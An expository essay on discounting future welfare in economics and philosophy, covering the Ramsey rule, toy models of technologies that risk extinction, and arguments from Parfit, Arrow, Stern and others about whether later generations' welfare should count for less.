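# Discounting Future Welfare and the Adoption of Technologies That Risk Catastrophe

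## What discounting is and why the delay of a harm matters

Discounting future welfare means giving it less weight the later it occurs. A government that discounts welfare at 1% a year treats an injury next year as slightly less bad than the same injury today, and an injury a century from now as a little over a third as bad. Economists have used discounting in models of saving since the 1920s, and governments use it to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether it is defensible to discount later welfare that belongs to other people, a question that was already debated before the 1920s.

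Discounting matters for technologies that bring benefits soon and may bring disaster much later. On one view, it leads people, firms and governments to adopt such technologies, because the disaster would fall mostly on later generations, whose welfare counts for little in the decision. This view combines a moral claim, that discounting is unjustified, with a causal claim, that discounting explains the choices people have made. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, discounting might be unjustified but have had no influence on the building of nuclear weapons.

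### Reasons to give the future less weight

Most people would rather have £100 now than £100 in thirty years, and they can have good reasons for this without caring any less about the future. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for wanting utility, the economists' word for welfare, sooner rather than later. The rate of pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later.

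Economic growth is a separate reason to discount. If people in thirty years are richer, an extra £100 will do less for them than for someone today. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* describes this as using time as a proxy for wealth, since the date matters only because wealth tends to rise over time. If people in the future turned out to be poorer, the same reasoning would give later money more weight.

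Another reason to discount future money is that money can be invested. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, pointed out that anyone who can lend at interest must be equally pleased with £1 now and £1 plus interest in a year, since they can always exchange one for the other. This determines how they discount money, but not how they discount welfare. People also discount because the future is uncertain. Someone promised £100 may die before receiving it, or the person who promised it may go bankrupt.

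Only some of these reasons for discounting apply when the harm is extinction. Investment returns can justify allowing a harm and paying compensation later, but after an extinction nobody is left to compensate. Growth makes extra consumption less valuable to people who already have plenty, but that is no reason to think their lives matter less. Uncertainty still applies, because welfare that may never exist is worth less in expectation. Pure time preference also applies, if it is justified at all.

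### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine growth and pure time preference in a formula that descends from Ramsey's paper, in which the young Cambridge mathematician asked how much of its income a nation should save. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future goods or money, as opposed to welfare, count for less. The Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a person twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound. When γ is 2, that person gets a quarter as much.

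The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) sets out the reasoning behind the rule in full. Suppose people give up a little consumption this year to have more next year. To keep total welfare from falling, they need a return of ρ to make up for the delay, plus γ times g because next year's consumers are richer by g and so get less from each pound.

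*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's draft of a survey that appeared in 2017, lists the values that climate economists have put into the rule. In 2008 William Nordhaus used 1% for ρ, 2 for γ and 2% for growth, which gives r = 1 + (2 × 2) = 5% a year. After a century of 2% growth people are about 7.4 times as rich, and with γ at 2 an extra pound does them about one fifty-fifth as much good. Pure time preference then reduces the value of that benefit to 37% of its size. At this rate, preventing £1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth about £6,700 today. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for γ and 1.3% for growth, which gives a rate of 1.4%, and at that rate preventing the same damage is worth about £247,000.

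Greaves attributes the disagreement between the two over how much to spend on cutting emissions almost entirely to this gap in r. But only a quarter of the 3.6-percentage-point gap comes from ρ, and the other 2.7 points come from the growth term.

So a high r is poor evidence of a high ρ, as Nordhaus's own work shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that in 1994 he set ρ at 3% and γ at 1. With growth at 2%, that again makes r equal to 5%. A planner deciding on a sea wall would get the same answer from the 1994 values as from the 2008 ones. The choice of values would matter to a planner worried about extinction in a hundred years, because welfare at that date keeps 5% of its weight under the 1994 values and 37% under the 2008 ones.

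The symbols are also confusing because they vary between papers. Many papers use δ for the rate of pure time preference, which this report calls ρ. *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, a report for HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, uses ρ for a broader rate that includes pure time preference as one component.

### Discounting for the chance of extinction

The term for pure time preference in a discount rate often also includes an allowance for catastrophe. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard rate shrinks the expected value of later welfare exponentially, just as a constant rate of pure time preference does. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, so a planner who cares equally about every generation will still multiply welfare a century away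 by about 0.9. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result for a family line. If births exactly replace deaths, and the family cares about its descendants as much as about itself, the hazard rate of extinction is the only discount rate left.

According to Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Stern's 0.1% was entirely an allowance for an assumed background risk of human extinction, so his pure time preference in the strict sense was zero. They add that a discount rate should include only background risk, which the decision does not affect. Risk that the decision creates must be counted among its costs, at the full value of the welfare that would be lost. If that risk were included in the discount rate instead, a more dangerous technology would reduce the weight given to the welfare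 of the people it endangers.

A technology can create a one-time risk, incurred when the technology is introduced, or a continuing risk, which persists or grows for as long as the technology is in use. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) draw a closely related distinction between "transition risk", which depends on how fast technology is developing, and "state risk", which depends on the level it has reached. They give a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as one example of a source of state risk. The danger lasts as long as the ability does, unless something offsets it.

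### What compounding does

Small yearly rates have large effects over centuries. At a ρ of 0.1% a year, welfare 100 years away keeps 90% of its weight and welfare 500 years away keeps 61%. At 1% the figures are 37% and 0.7%. At 3% they are 5% and less than a millionth.

The last figure means that a planner who discounts at 3% would let more than three million people die 500 years from now to save one person today. Lower rates only postpone this sort of result. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay on an online forum, calculates that at 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third as much as the welfare of one person alive today.

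Ramsey used a much lower rate as an illustration, about three-quarters of a per cent a year, at which the weight given to welfare halves with every hundred years of delay. Even at that rate, welfare a thousand years away counts for about a thousandth as much as welfare today.

### A technology that ends the world later

A simplified case shows how discounting bears on risky technology. A social planner, the decision-maker in economic models who chooses for society to maximise total welfare, must decide whether to adopt a technology. Without it, welfare is 1 a year for ever. With it, welfare is 2% higher every year until year T, when everyone dies. All of this is certain, and there are no other risks.

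With continuous discounting, the future without the technology has a total value of 1/ρ. With the technology the total is (1 + b)(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ, where b is the benefit, here 0.02, and e^(−ρT) is the weight that welfare keeps after T years. The planner adopts when the second total is larger, which happens when

e^(−ρT) < b/(1 + b)

The right-hand side is 0.0196. At a ρ of 3%, the left-hand side drops below it once T passes about 131 years. For this planner, just over 98% of the value of the entire future lies in the next 131 years, so a 2% gain over those years is enough to make up for losing everything afterwards. For the gain to make up for the loss at a ρ of 1%, the extinction has to be at least 393 years off, and at 0.1% at least 3,932 years.

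Without discounting, the infinite sums are no longer useful, but the planner can still reach an answer if the future has a fixed length. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a planner who does not discount adopts the technology only if it leaves at least 980,000 of those years.

If the harm is a continuing risk instead of an event at a fixed date, the technology adds a constant hazard rate h for as long as it is in use. The total with the technology is then (1 + b)/(ρ + h), and the planner adopts it when h is less than bρ. The acceptable yearly risk is therefore proportional to ρ, so a planner who discounts thirty times as fast will accept thirty times the risk.

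Suppose instead that the technology kills everyone on its first day with probability p and is otherwise safe forever. The planner compares (1 − p)(1 + b)/ρ with 1/ρ. The ρ cancels, so the cutoff for p is b/(1 + b), or about 2%, whatever the discount rate.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Certain extinction: earliest date accepted | Continuing risk: highest hazard accepted | One-time risk today: highest chance accepted |
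|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 131 years | 1 in 1,667 a year | about 2% |
| 1% | 393 years | 1 in 5,000 a year | about 2% |
| 0.1% | 3,932 years | 1 in 50,000 a year | about 2% |

In the middle columns, discounting makes the planner more tolerant of danger because the harm comes later than the benefit. In the last column, the gamble risks the whole future and improves it in the same proportion, so discounting shrinks the harm and the benefit equally.

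The cancellation depends on the benefit lasting as long as the world does. If the 2% gain lasted only fifty years, a planner with ρ at 3% would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 1.5%, while a planner with ρ at 0.1% would accept only about 0.1%. The risk is immediate in both cases, but much of the welfare that extinction would destroy lies beyond the fifty years of gains. The effect of discounting depends on when the losses fall relative to the gains, so looking only at the date of the accident can be misleading.

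The case also assumes that refusing the technology is perfectly safe. A background hazard rate of 0.1% a year would give even a planner with no pure time preference the cutoff of 3,932 years, because humanity would probably be gone by then. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also object to the assumption because, where dangerous technologies already exist, further development can lower total risk by bringing solutions sooner. Full growth models have to account for that possibility and for benefits that change as people get richer.

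### Present bias and indifference to the unborn

The planner in these examples discounts at a constant rate and never wants to revise the plan. Ramsey argued that only a constant rate prevents such revisions if successive generations are to share the same system of preferences. Suppose people applied a higher rate to the next fifty years than to later ones. In 1928, they would weigh the year 2000 against the year 2050 at the low rate. People in 2000 would make the same comparison at the high rate and would overturn the plan.

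People often overturn their own plans. Psychologists usually describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person is more impatient about the near future than about the far future (Cheung 2024). The leading model in behavioural economics is simpler and uses present bias, which is an extra weight on the present compared with every later period.

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, illustrate present bias with a choice between exercise and a nap. Suppose exercise takes effort valued at 6 immediately and brings a health benefit of 8 later, and the person multiplies everything after today by one half. Exercising today is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth half of 8 − 6, or +1, so the person plans to exercise then. When tomorrow comes, exercising is again worth −2, and the person naps again.

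Present bias on its own does little to make a catastrophe three centuries away acceptable. The same factor of one half applies to next year's benefits and to the losses in year 300, so it cancels out of almost the whole comparison. But it can delay precautions that require sacrifices today. One way to detect it is to offer a legislature a safety rule that takes effect in five years. A present-biased legislature should be willing to vote for the rule, while one with a high steady ρ has no such reason to prefer the postponed version.

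In one version of the model, the bias does reach across centuries. Ericson and Laibson note that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used the model in 1968, applying it to generations instead of moments in one life. In this version, everyone now living gets extra weight, and all later generations share the same reduced weight however far off they are.

Someone who isn't impatient can also ignore the year 2300 because nobody now alive will see it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and in the version relevant here only people who already exist count. Someone with this view would accept the technology in the toy case as soon as T lay beyond the lifespan of everyone now living, which may be close to the 131 years for a planner with ρ at 3%. If the technology raised welfare by 0.1% instead of 2%, the discounting planner would need T to be at least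 230 years, but the minimum T for the person who counts only the living would stay the same.

Self-interest can also lead people to discount the future. Growiec and Prettner show that a purely selfish person with no pure time preference discounts at roughly the sum of the yearly chance of dying and the hazard rate of extinction, and has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. A 1% yearly chance of dying would make that person behave like someone with a ρ of 1%.

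### The claim in a form that evidence can test

Growiec and Prettner also argue that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they should discount more heavily, which makes investing in prevention less attractive. They offer this as part of the explanation for why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes, from pandemics to those that advanced AI might cause. The same cut in the hazard rate adds fewer expected years when the rate is high. At 1% a year, humanity can expect another 100 years, and cutting the rate by 0.1 percentage points adds about 11. At 0.2% a year, the same cut raises the expected years from 500 to 1,000.

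Their paper presents a model, however, and contains no data on actual decisions to adopt or refuse a technology. The mechanism also works only once people acknowledge the risk. Growiec and Prettner observe that people in politics currently seem to treat the risk as close to zero, and suggest that people dismiss dangers that have never materialised. Such disbelief differs from impatience and needs a different remedy.

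To be testable, the claim has to hold such beliefs fixed. It would then be that, among decision-makers who agree about the size of a risk, its date and the benefits of the technology, those with a higher ρ are more willing to adopt it, and that a lower ρ would have led some actual adopters to refuse or wait. If that is right, moving the same catastrophe from 300 years away to 30 should change decisions, while the discount rate should matter little for gambles whose gains and losses fall over the same years. Records of real decisions should show that people considered the distant harm but gave it little weight because it was distant. Records in which nobody raised the harm, or in which officials feared that a rival country would go first, would be evidence of other causes.

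Measured discount rates are of limited help because they vary widely and can be misleading. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which adults in experiments discounted at an average of about 33% a year, while economists calibrating models of whole economies use rates of around 5%. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" both across and within studies, and attributed part of it to the assumption that a single rate can represent every motive people have when they choose between now and later. Ericson and Laibson also point out that a perfectly patient person who is unsure of the hazard rate will seem to discount the near future more steeply than the far future, because the longer nothing goes wrong, the more likely it is that the hazard was low all along.

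None of this bears directly on the moral question of whether people should discount future welfare. That depends on whether the date of a person's life can affect how much their welfare counts, and on how much the living must give up for those who come later. Models can be used to work out what a planner with a given ρ would accept, but they are evidence about history only to the extent that real governments and firms resemble that planner.

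## The moral case against discounting future welfare

Suppose two people suffer equally painful and long-lasting injuries, one this year and the other in 2300. It is hard to see why the later date should make the second injury matter less. Beard and Kaczmarek quote the political philosopher Simon Caney, who calls this the most common argument for setting ρ at zero. They defend some discounting, but they think it absurd to hold that present welfare is simply better than later welfare. Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that ρ should be zero.

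### Impartiality from Sidgwick to Harrod

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian philosopher, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. But as Mintz-Woo explains in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), Sidgwick accepted that people may depart from equal treatment when they cannot be sure how their actions will affect the future. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Sidgwick also warned that an economy run purely on competition may provide too little for distant generations.

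The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou offered a psychological explanation for the shortfall. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he wrote that people prefer a pleasure now to an equal and equally certain pleasure later because their "telescopic faculty is defective", so later pleasures look smaller than they are. He pointed out that past pleasures seem to shrink in the same way. He also argued that giving in to impatience gains people nothing overall, since someone who has to wait is frustrated this year but pleased next year. A person who discounts pleasures at 5% a year will work for a reward ten years away only if it brings roughly 1.63 times the satisfaction that the same effort would bring today.

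The argument so far is against imprudence, because the person who is impatient now is also the one who loses later. Harm to later generations needs a different argument. Pigou recognised that someone deciding whether to plant a forest may die before it matures, and may scarcely care about the strangers who will own it. Such a person may judge the strangers' future pleasure accurately and still not plant the trees. The fault, if there is one, is partiality rather than poor foresight. Pigou thought the state should correct for both to some degree, and called government "the trustee for unborn generations".

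Pigou also blamed discounting for waste. His examples included miners who ruined poorer coal seams to get at the best ones, fishing that ignored breeding seasons, and fast ships that burned huge amounts of coal to save an hour on the way to New York. He did not measure how much of this waste came from discounting, and it has other possible causes. For example, even perfectly patient fishermen may overfish if they expect their rivals to take whatever they leave.

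Ramsey took the same moral view in a 1928 paper. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination, but he did not argue for the point. Yet in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) gives a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the rate for public decisions in the paper. Someone can care little about the distant future and still think that a government should not share that attitude.

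In 1948, the Oxford economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference a polite name for greed and for passion overcoming reason.

### What the date stands in for

Some of the disagreement between economists and philosophers comes from a difference in what they discount. Broome observes in *Discounting the Future* (1994) that economists usually discount commodities, the things people buy and sell, while philosophers usually think about discounting well-being. He thinks there are sound reasons to discount most commodities. An economist who discounts money at 5% and a philosopher who holds that ρ is zero may therefore agree, if the growth term accounts for the whole 5%.

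In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined six arguments for discounting welfare itself. He and the economist Tyler Cowen repeated the case against discounting in 1992. They ask what fact each argument depends on. Where the argument is a good one, that fact is something other than the date. They then ask whether the fact changes by a fixed percentage every year. If it does not, a discount rate will give wrong answers whenever the fact departs from that fixed pattern, and a planner would do better to count the fact directly.

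Parfit accepted that distant effects are often less likely to happen, which is a common reason given for discounting them, but he denied that they matter less if they do happen. His example was deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit put the figure at over a billion, which would take about 425 years.) A prediction that medicine will have found a cure by then is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not make each death that happens matter 285 million times less.

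Uncertainty also rarely grows at a steady rate. A cure might remove most of the danger in a single decade, while the chance that an earthquake has hit a burial site keeps rising. The growth is steady only when the hazard rate is constant. Mintz-Woo uses such hazards to defend a small positive discount rate, but accepts that this rate reflects something that correlates with time, not time itself.

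Another argument for discounting is that people can reinvest early benefits to produce more later. Parfit replied that this is true of money but not of everything people value. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and that enjoyment could not have been invested at interest. He also considered a policy that causes genetic deformities. Suppose a government will pay £100,000 to each affected child. At 5% interest, it must set aside about £95,000 now for a payment next year, but only about £38,000 for a payment in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad for the child. If nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the government will pay no compensation and there will be no such saving, but a planner who had built the saving into a discount rate might not notice that it had disappeared.

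The growth term in the Ramsey rule already allows for later people being richer. Adding the same allowance to ρ would be a mistake, because some later people may be no better off than people today.

Some economists defend discounting because they fear that without it the present generation would have to sacrifice too much for future ones. In Ramsey's example, which assumes no discounting, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Parfit thought the right response was to say directly that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. Discounting is a poor substitute because it also changes decisions that involve no extra sacrifice. Suppose a government can prevent either ten deaths in ten years or a thousand deaths in 110 years, at the same cost. With a discount rate ρ of 5%, it will choose to prevent the ten deaths.

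People also have special duties to their own families, and governments may have special duties to their citizens' children and grandchildren. Parfit gave this some weight, but he did not think concern for descendants should keep falling indefinitely. People may reasonably care more about their children than their grandchildren, but it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth. He also denied that kinship excuses serious harm. If the US government expected fallout from nuclear tests to kill several people, it could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Mogensen thinks philosophers may have neglected reasons based on special relationships, and uses them to defend discounting.

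The remaining argument is that a democratic government should discount future welfare because its voters do. Parfit replied that this argument is about whether a government may overrule its voters, and leaves open whether the voters are right to discount. A majority vote for an aggressive war, for example, would not make the war right.

Distance in space correlates with many of the same things. People usually live with their families, and nearer to most of their fellow citizens than to most foreigners. But nobody proposes to discount a death by some percentage for every yard between the victim and the decision-maker. Parfit concluded that a yearly rate is just as hard to justify. The comparison shows that a correlation is not enough to justify discounting, although time and space may still differ in some way that matters. Beard and Kaczmarek, for example, defend discounting partly on the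 grounds that people can affect the future but not the past.

Parfit argues against discounting future welfare by rejecting each argument for it that he knew of, so someone may still find a better one. But it would have to justify a fixed yearly discount rate that continues for centuries and applies to harms as serious as death.

### The Risky Policy

Parfit also devised an example in which rejecting discounting is not enough to explain what is wrong with a choice. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for the next hundred years, but it involves burying nuclear waste where earthquakes may eventually happen. The community chooses it, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. The radiation affects only people born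 after the release. It gives them an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about 40, and their lives are still worth living.

If an earthquake kills 10,000 people 500 years from now, a planner who discounts future welfare at 1% a year gives their deaths about as much weight as 69 deaths today. Setting the rate at zero corrects this but leaves what Parfit called the non-identity problem unsolved.

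Who exists depends on when people conceive. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An energy policy changes people's jobs and daily routines, so it changes who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit thought that after a century or two, nobody alive in the community would have existed under the other policy. The people who die from the radiation would therefore never have lived if the community had chosen the Safe Policy. Their lives are worth living, so the Risky Policy is not worse for them or for anyone else. But it kills thousands of people, which is clearly a bad effect, so Parfit concluded that a choice can have a bad effect even if it is worse for no one.

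This problem would remain even if everyone agreed that ρ is zero, and people who solved it could still disagree about how much a death in 500 years should count. It can also arise within one family. In another of Parfit's cases, Ruth has an inherited disease that kills only males, at about 40. She could pay for in vitro fertilisation, which would guarantee her a daughter, but she saves the money and has a son who inherits the disease. He cannot complain that she made him worse off, because paying for the treatment would have given her a different child.

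One possible solution is that the victims have a right to a full life. To test this, Parfit compared Ruth with Jane, whose disease kills sons and daughters alike and who cannot have a healthy child. Both women's children die at about 40, so the children have the same complaint about their rights. But Ruth's choice seems worse than Jane's, because Ruth could have had a child who would have lived longer. Rights may explain part of what is wrong with Ruth's choice, but they cannot explain why it seems worse than Jane's. The community is in Ruth's position, since under the Safe Policy it would have had different descendants, who would not have died from radiation.

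We might also blame the community as we blame a careless driver, but the two differ in what they can know. Suppose a driver causes a crash in which someone loses a leg, and the injury later saves the victim from conscription and death in a war. The driver is still to blame, because he had no way to know that the crash would save a life. But a community that understands the non-identity problem knows in advance that its victims will owe their existence to the policy.

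Parfit proposed that when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. On this principle, it is worse for thousands of people to die at 40 than for thousands of different people to live to old age. Parfit admitted he had not found an acceptable principle for cases where the numbers differ. Until someone did, he suggested concealing the non-identity problem from the people who decide on nuclear energy. He thought they would be more likely to decide correctly if they believed, falsely, that the Risky Policy was against its victims' interests.

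The problem also affects economists' usual criticism of pollution, which is that it is inefficient, meaning that someone could be better off without anyone else being worse off. In *Efficiency and future generations*, Broome argues that common notions of efficiency fail for harms such as greenhouse gas emissions, because the outcomes being compared contain different people or different numbers of people. He proposes a new notion for these cases.

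### When the loss is people who never exist

Ramsey's paper describes a community that lasts forever and never changes in size. He took future numbers of people as given (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so in his model saving affects how well off later people are, but not how many there are.

Extinction kills the people alive at the time and prevents the births of everyone who would have come after them. Suppose the population would otherwise have stayed at eight billion for a million years, with everyone living to 80. About 100 million people would have been born each year, or 100 trillion in all. If it is a loss when good lives never begin, that loss involves 12,500 times as many people as the deaths do. If it is not, the deaths account for most of what is bad about extinction. Setting ρ at zero gives full weight to the welfare of a person in the year 3000 if that person exists, but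 it does not settle whether it is bad if the person never exists.

Parfit thought that human extinction would be an enormous loss. In his view, going from a nuclear war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone would be much worse than going from peace to the 99% war, even though the step from peace adds 99 times as many deaths. The Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Utilitarians such as Sidgwick would reach Parfit's conclusion by considering all the happiness that would never exist. Parfit noted that people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could also reach it if they care about what humanity might still achieve in science, art and justice.

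One argument for counting missing lives compares starting a life with saving one. If it is good for a baby to have its life saved just after it began, it is hard to deny that it was also good for the baby that its life began. Parfit thought this view at least defensible. A good life can be good for the person who has it even if that person would otherwise never have existed to miss it, so the view does not require treating people who never exist as victims.

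On the person-affecting view, a good life that never begins is no loss, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. Parfit illustrated the disagreement with a couple who are undecided about having another child, who would have a very good life and make nobody else worse off. Many people think the couple have no moral reason to have the child, which is hard to explain if a missing good life is a serious loss. Counting missing lives can also lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which he found hard to accept. If every life worth living adds to the total, for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

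Judging outcomes by average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has the odd implication that extinction, apart from the deaths, would be bad only if later lives would have raised the average. Preventing even very good lives would be an improvement if they would have lowered the average.

Denying that missing lives are a loss has awkward results too. Imagine a technology that makes everyone infertile three hundred years from now but does no other damage to their health, so the last generation grows old with no one to follow it. Someone who counts missing lives as a loss will think this almost as bad as killing everyone, while someone who does not will object only to the effects on the people then alive, who cannot have children and will have no younger people to look after them. If machines could look after them well and they did not mind being childless, there would be little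 to object to on this view.

The social planner who considered a technology that raises welfare by 2% and later kills everyone had already taken a side in this dispute by counting missing lives as a loss. The planner added up welfare over every year in which people would have lived, which is why a planner with ρ at zero would give up so little of the future. Someone who gives missing lives no weight would compare the 2% gain only with the early deaths of the people alive at the end. If those people lost forty years each on average, the gain would make up for their deaths after 2,000 years, even with ρ at zero.

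## The moral case for discounting, and the replies

Many people who defend a positive ρ agree that an injury in 2300 would be as bad as the same injury today. They discount it because of other factors that come with the delay, or because they cannot accept the results of treating every generation equally.

### Later people may never exist

Stern discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which amounts to nearly a 10% chance of extinction per century. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations*, defend this kind of discounting as a form of equal treatment. Their planner maximises the expected total welfare of everyone who will ever live. A generation with a 90% chance of existing gets a weight of 0.9, but everyone who does exist counts the same.

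Simon Caney rejects even this. According to Mintz-Woo's *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Caney holds that an 85% chance of a harm calls for as much action as a certain harm, at least where human rights are at stake. His view is harder to accept when the chance of harm is 1% instead of 85%.

A more common objection is that 0.1% is too high. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees that uncertainty is the only good reason to discount welfare, but puts the rate at 0.01% a year, or about a 1% chance of extinction per century. The choice of rate makes little difference for welfare a hundred years away, which keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 99% at Ng's. Welfare 5,000 years away keeps 0.7% of its weight at Stern's rate and 61% at Ng's.

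A constant discount rate also assumes a constant hazard rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on an online forum, points out that Stern's figure implies humanity has less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which seems far too pessimistic. Some dangers may pass. The essay gives the example of superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone when it arrives but might be much less dangerous to any survivors. It may also be impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed, and people do not face a new chance each year that it will turn out to be possible.

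If the hazard falls, the discount rate should fall with it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the next two centuries and 0.001% after that. Humanity then has a 78% chance of surviving the next 5,000 years. A planner who kept discounting at 0.1% would give welfare at that date less than a hundredth of the weight it should have.

Uncertainty about the size of a constant hazard has a similar effect. Someone who finds Stern's and Ng's figures equally plausible should average the two chances of survival, which gives 31% at 5,000 years. A known hazard of about 0.024% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same chance.

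Mintz-Woo extends the argument from extinction to any event that would make today's choice irrelevant. The choice must not affect the event's probability, and the aftermath must be equally good or bad whatever people chose. An asteroid that kills everyone would qualify, but a plague might not, because earlier policies affect how many people it could infect. A catastrophe that the choice itself could cause would not qualify either. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, built a climate model in which policy changes the probability of extinction. That probability influenced which policy was best more than ordinary climate damage did.

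The chance of extinction from other causes is a good reason to discount future welfare, but only slightly. In a toy case where a technology raises welfare by 2% until it kills everyone, adopting it is acceptable only if that extinction is at least 3,932 years away under Stern's estimate of that chance, or about 39,000 years away under Ng's.

### Equal treatment may ask too much

The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted that morality seems to require treating all generations equally. But in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), he concluded that ρ must be positive, because otherwise the present generation would have to save an intolerable share of its income.

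Arrow's calculation uses an economy in which capital always earns the same return, α. When people save the right amount, this return equals the consumption discount rate, so α = ρ + γg. Consumption should therefore grow at g = (α − ρ)/γ. Capital has to grow at the same rate, which takes a fraction g/α of income. The best savings rate is

s = (1 − ρ/α)/γ

With ρ at zero, the savings rate is 1/γ, as Ramsey had already found. Arrow thought γ was probably 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of income. A family earning £30,000 a year would have to live on £10,000 or less. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and Ramsey had also said that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

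Arrow tentatively proposed a ρ of about 1%. In his own model, though, this lowers the savings rate only modestly, from 67% to 53% if capital earns 5%.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Savings rate if γ = 1.5 | Savings rate if γ = 3 | Savings rate if γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 1% | 53% | 27% | 16% |
| 3.5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |

To bring saving down to 20% by discounting alone, the planner needs a ρ of 3.5%. At that rate, welfare a century away gets only 3% of the weight of welfare today. Raising γ to 5 reduces saving by the same amount without discounting welfare. But with γ at 5, a person twice as rich as another gets only 1/32 as much benefit from an extra pound, so a consistent planner would also want very large transfers from rich to poor today. Mogensen, citing Greaves, adds that the required saving also depends on what economists assume about technical progress.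 If later people will be much richer whatever we do, there is less reason to save for them.

Parfit's answer was to limit how much any generation has to give up. Arrow reached a similar position. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he suggested that people need not comply fully with impartial morality. On his view, each generation may give full weight to its own welfare and a single lower weight to the welfare of every later generation, however distant.

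The next generation will favour itself too, so people deciding how much to save must consider how much of their savings their successors will spend. Arrow argued that the resulting path of saving looks much like the path a planner with a constant ρ would choose, even though no generation discounts that way. He took this as a foundation for a positive ρ. The result seems better suited to explaining why societies might act as if they discounted, because each generation in the model would still want its successors to treat everyone after them equally.

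Tarsney and Mintz-Woo disagree about whether excessive moral demands could justify discounting at all. Tarsney argues that they could not, because helping the world's poor may also demand too much, and nobody concludes from this that people matter less the further away they live. Mintz-Woo replies that the two burdens differ enormously. Rich people could end extreme poverty at a modest cost to each if they coordinated, but without discounting the far future, people might have to give up almost everything that did not improve humanity's chances of survival.

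Even if Arrow is right about saving, his argument excuses little in the toy case. Refusing the technology means giving up 2% of welfare each year, whereas his argument concerns giving up two-thirds of income. A rule that people never have to give up more than a tenth of their welfare for later generations would not excuse accepting the technology. Such a limit depends only on how much present people give up, so the result is the same whether the extinction is thirty or three thousand years away.

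### Endless futures are hard to rank

Some economists have defended discounting on logical grounds. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960, and later with Peter Diamond, that if the future has no end, a few reasonable-looking conditions on how to rank possible futures imply some impatience.

Suppose generations continue forever. Equal treatment requires that swapping the welfare of two generations makes a future no better or worse. Sensitivity requires that a future is better if it is better for one generation and worse for none. Continuity requires that the ranking of futures does not jump as they get closer and closer to each other. On one version, two futures are close if they are the same for a long enough time.

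Suppose the first generation has one unit of welfare and all the others have none. In a second possible future, only the second generation has that unit, in a third, only the third generation has it, and so on. Equal treatment makes all these futures equally good. But the later the unit arrives, the closer the future is to one in which nobody ever has any welfare. Continuity then implies that a future without welfare is as good as the first, while sensitivity implies that it is worse, so no ranking can satisfy all three conditions. Discounting avoids the contradiction by dropping equal treatment, so that the unit counts for less the later it arrives. Diamond showed in 1965 that a similar conflict arises under a stricter definition of closeness if the ranking has to give each future a numerical score.

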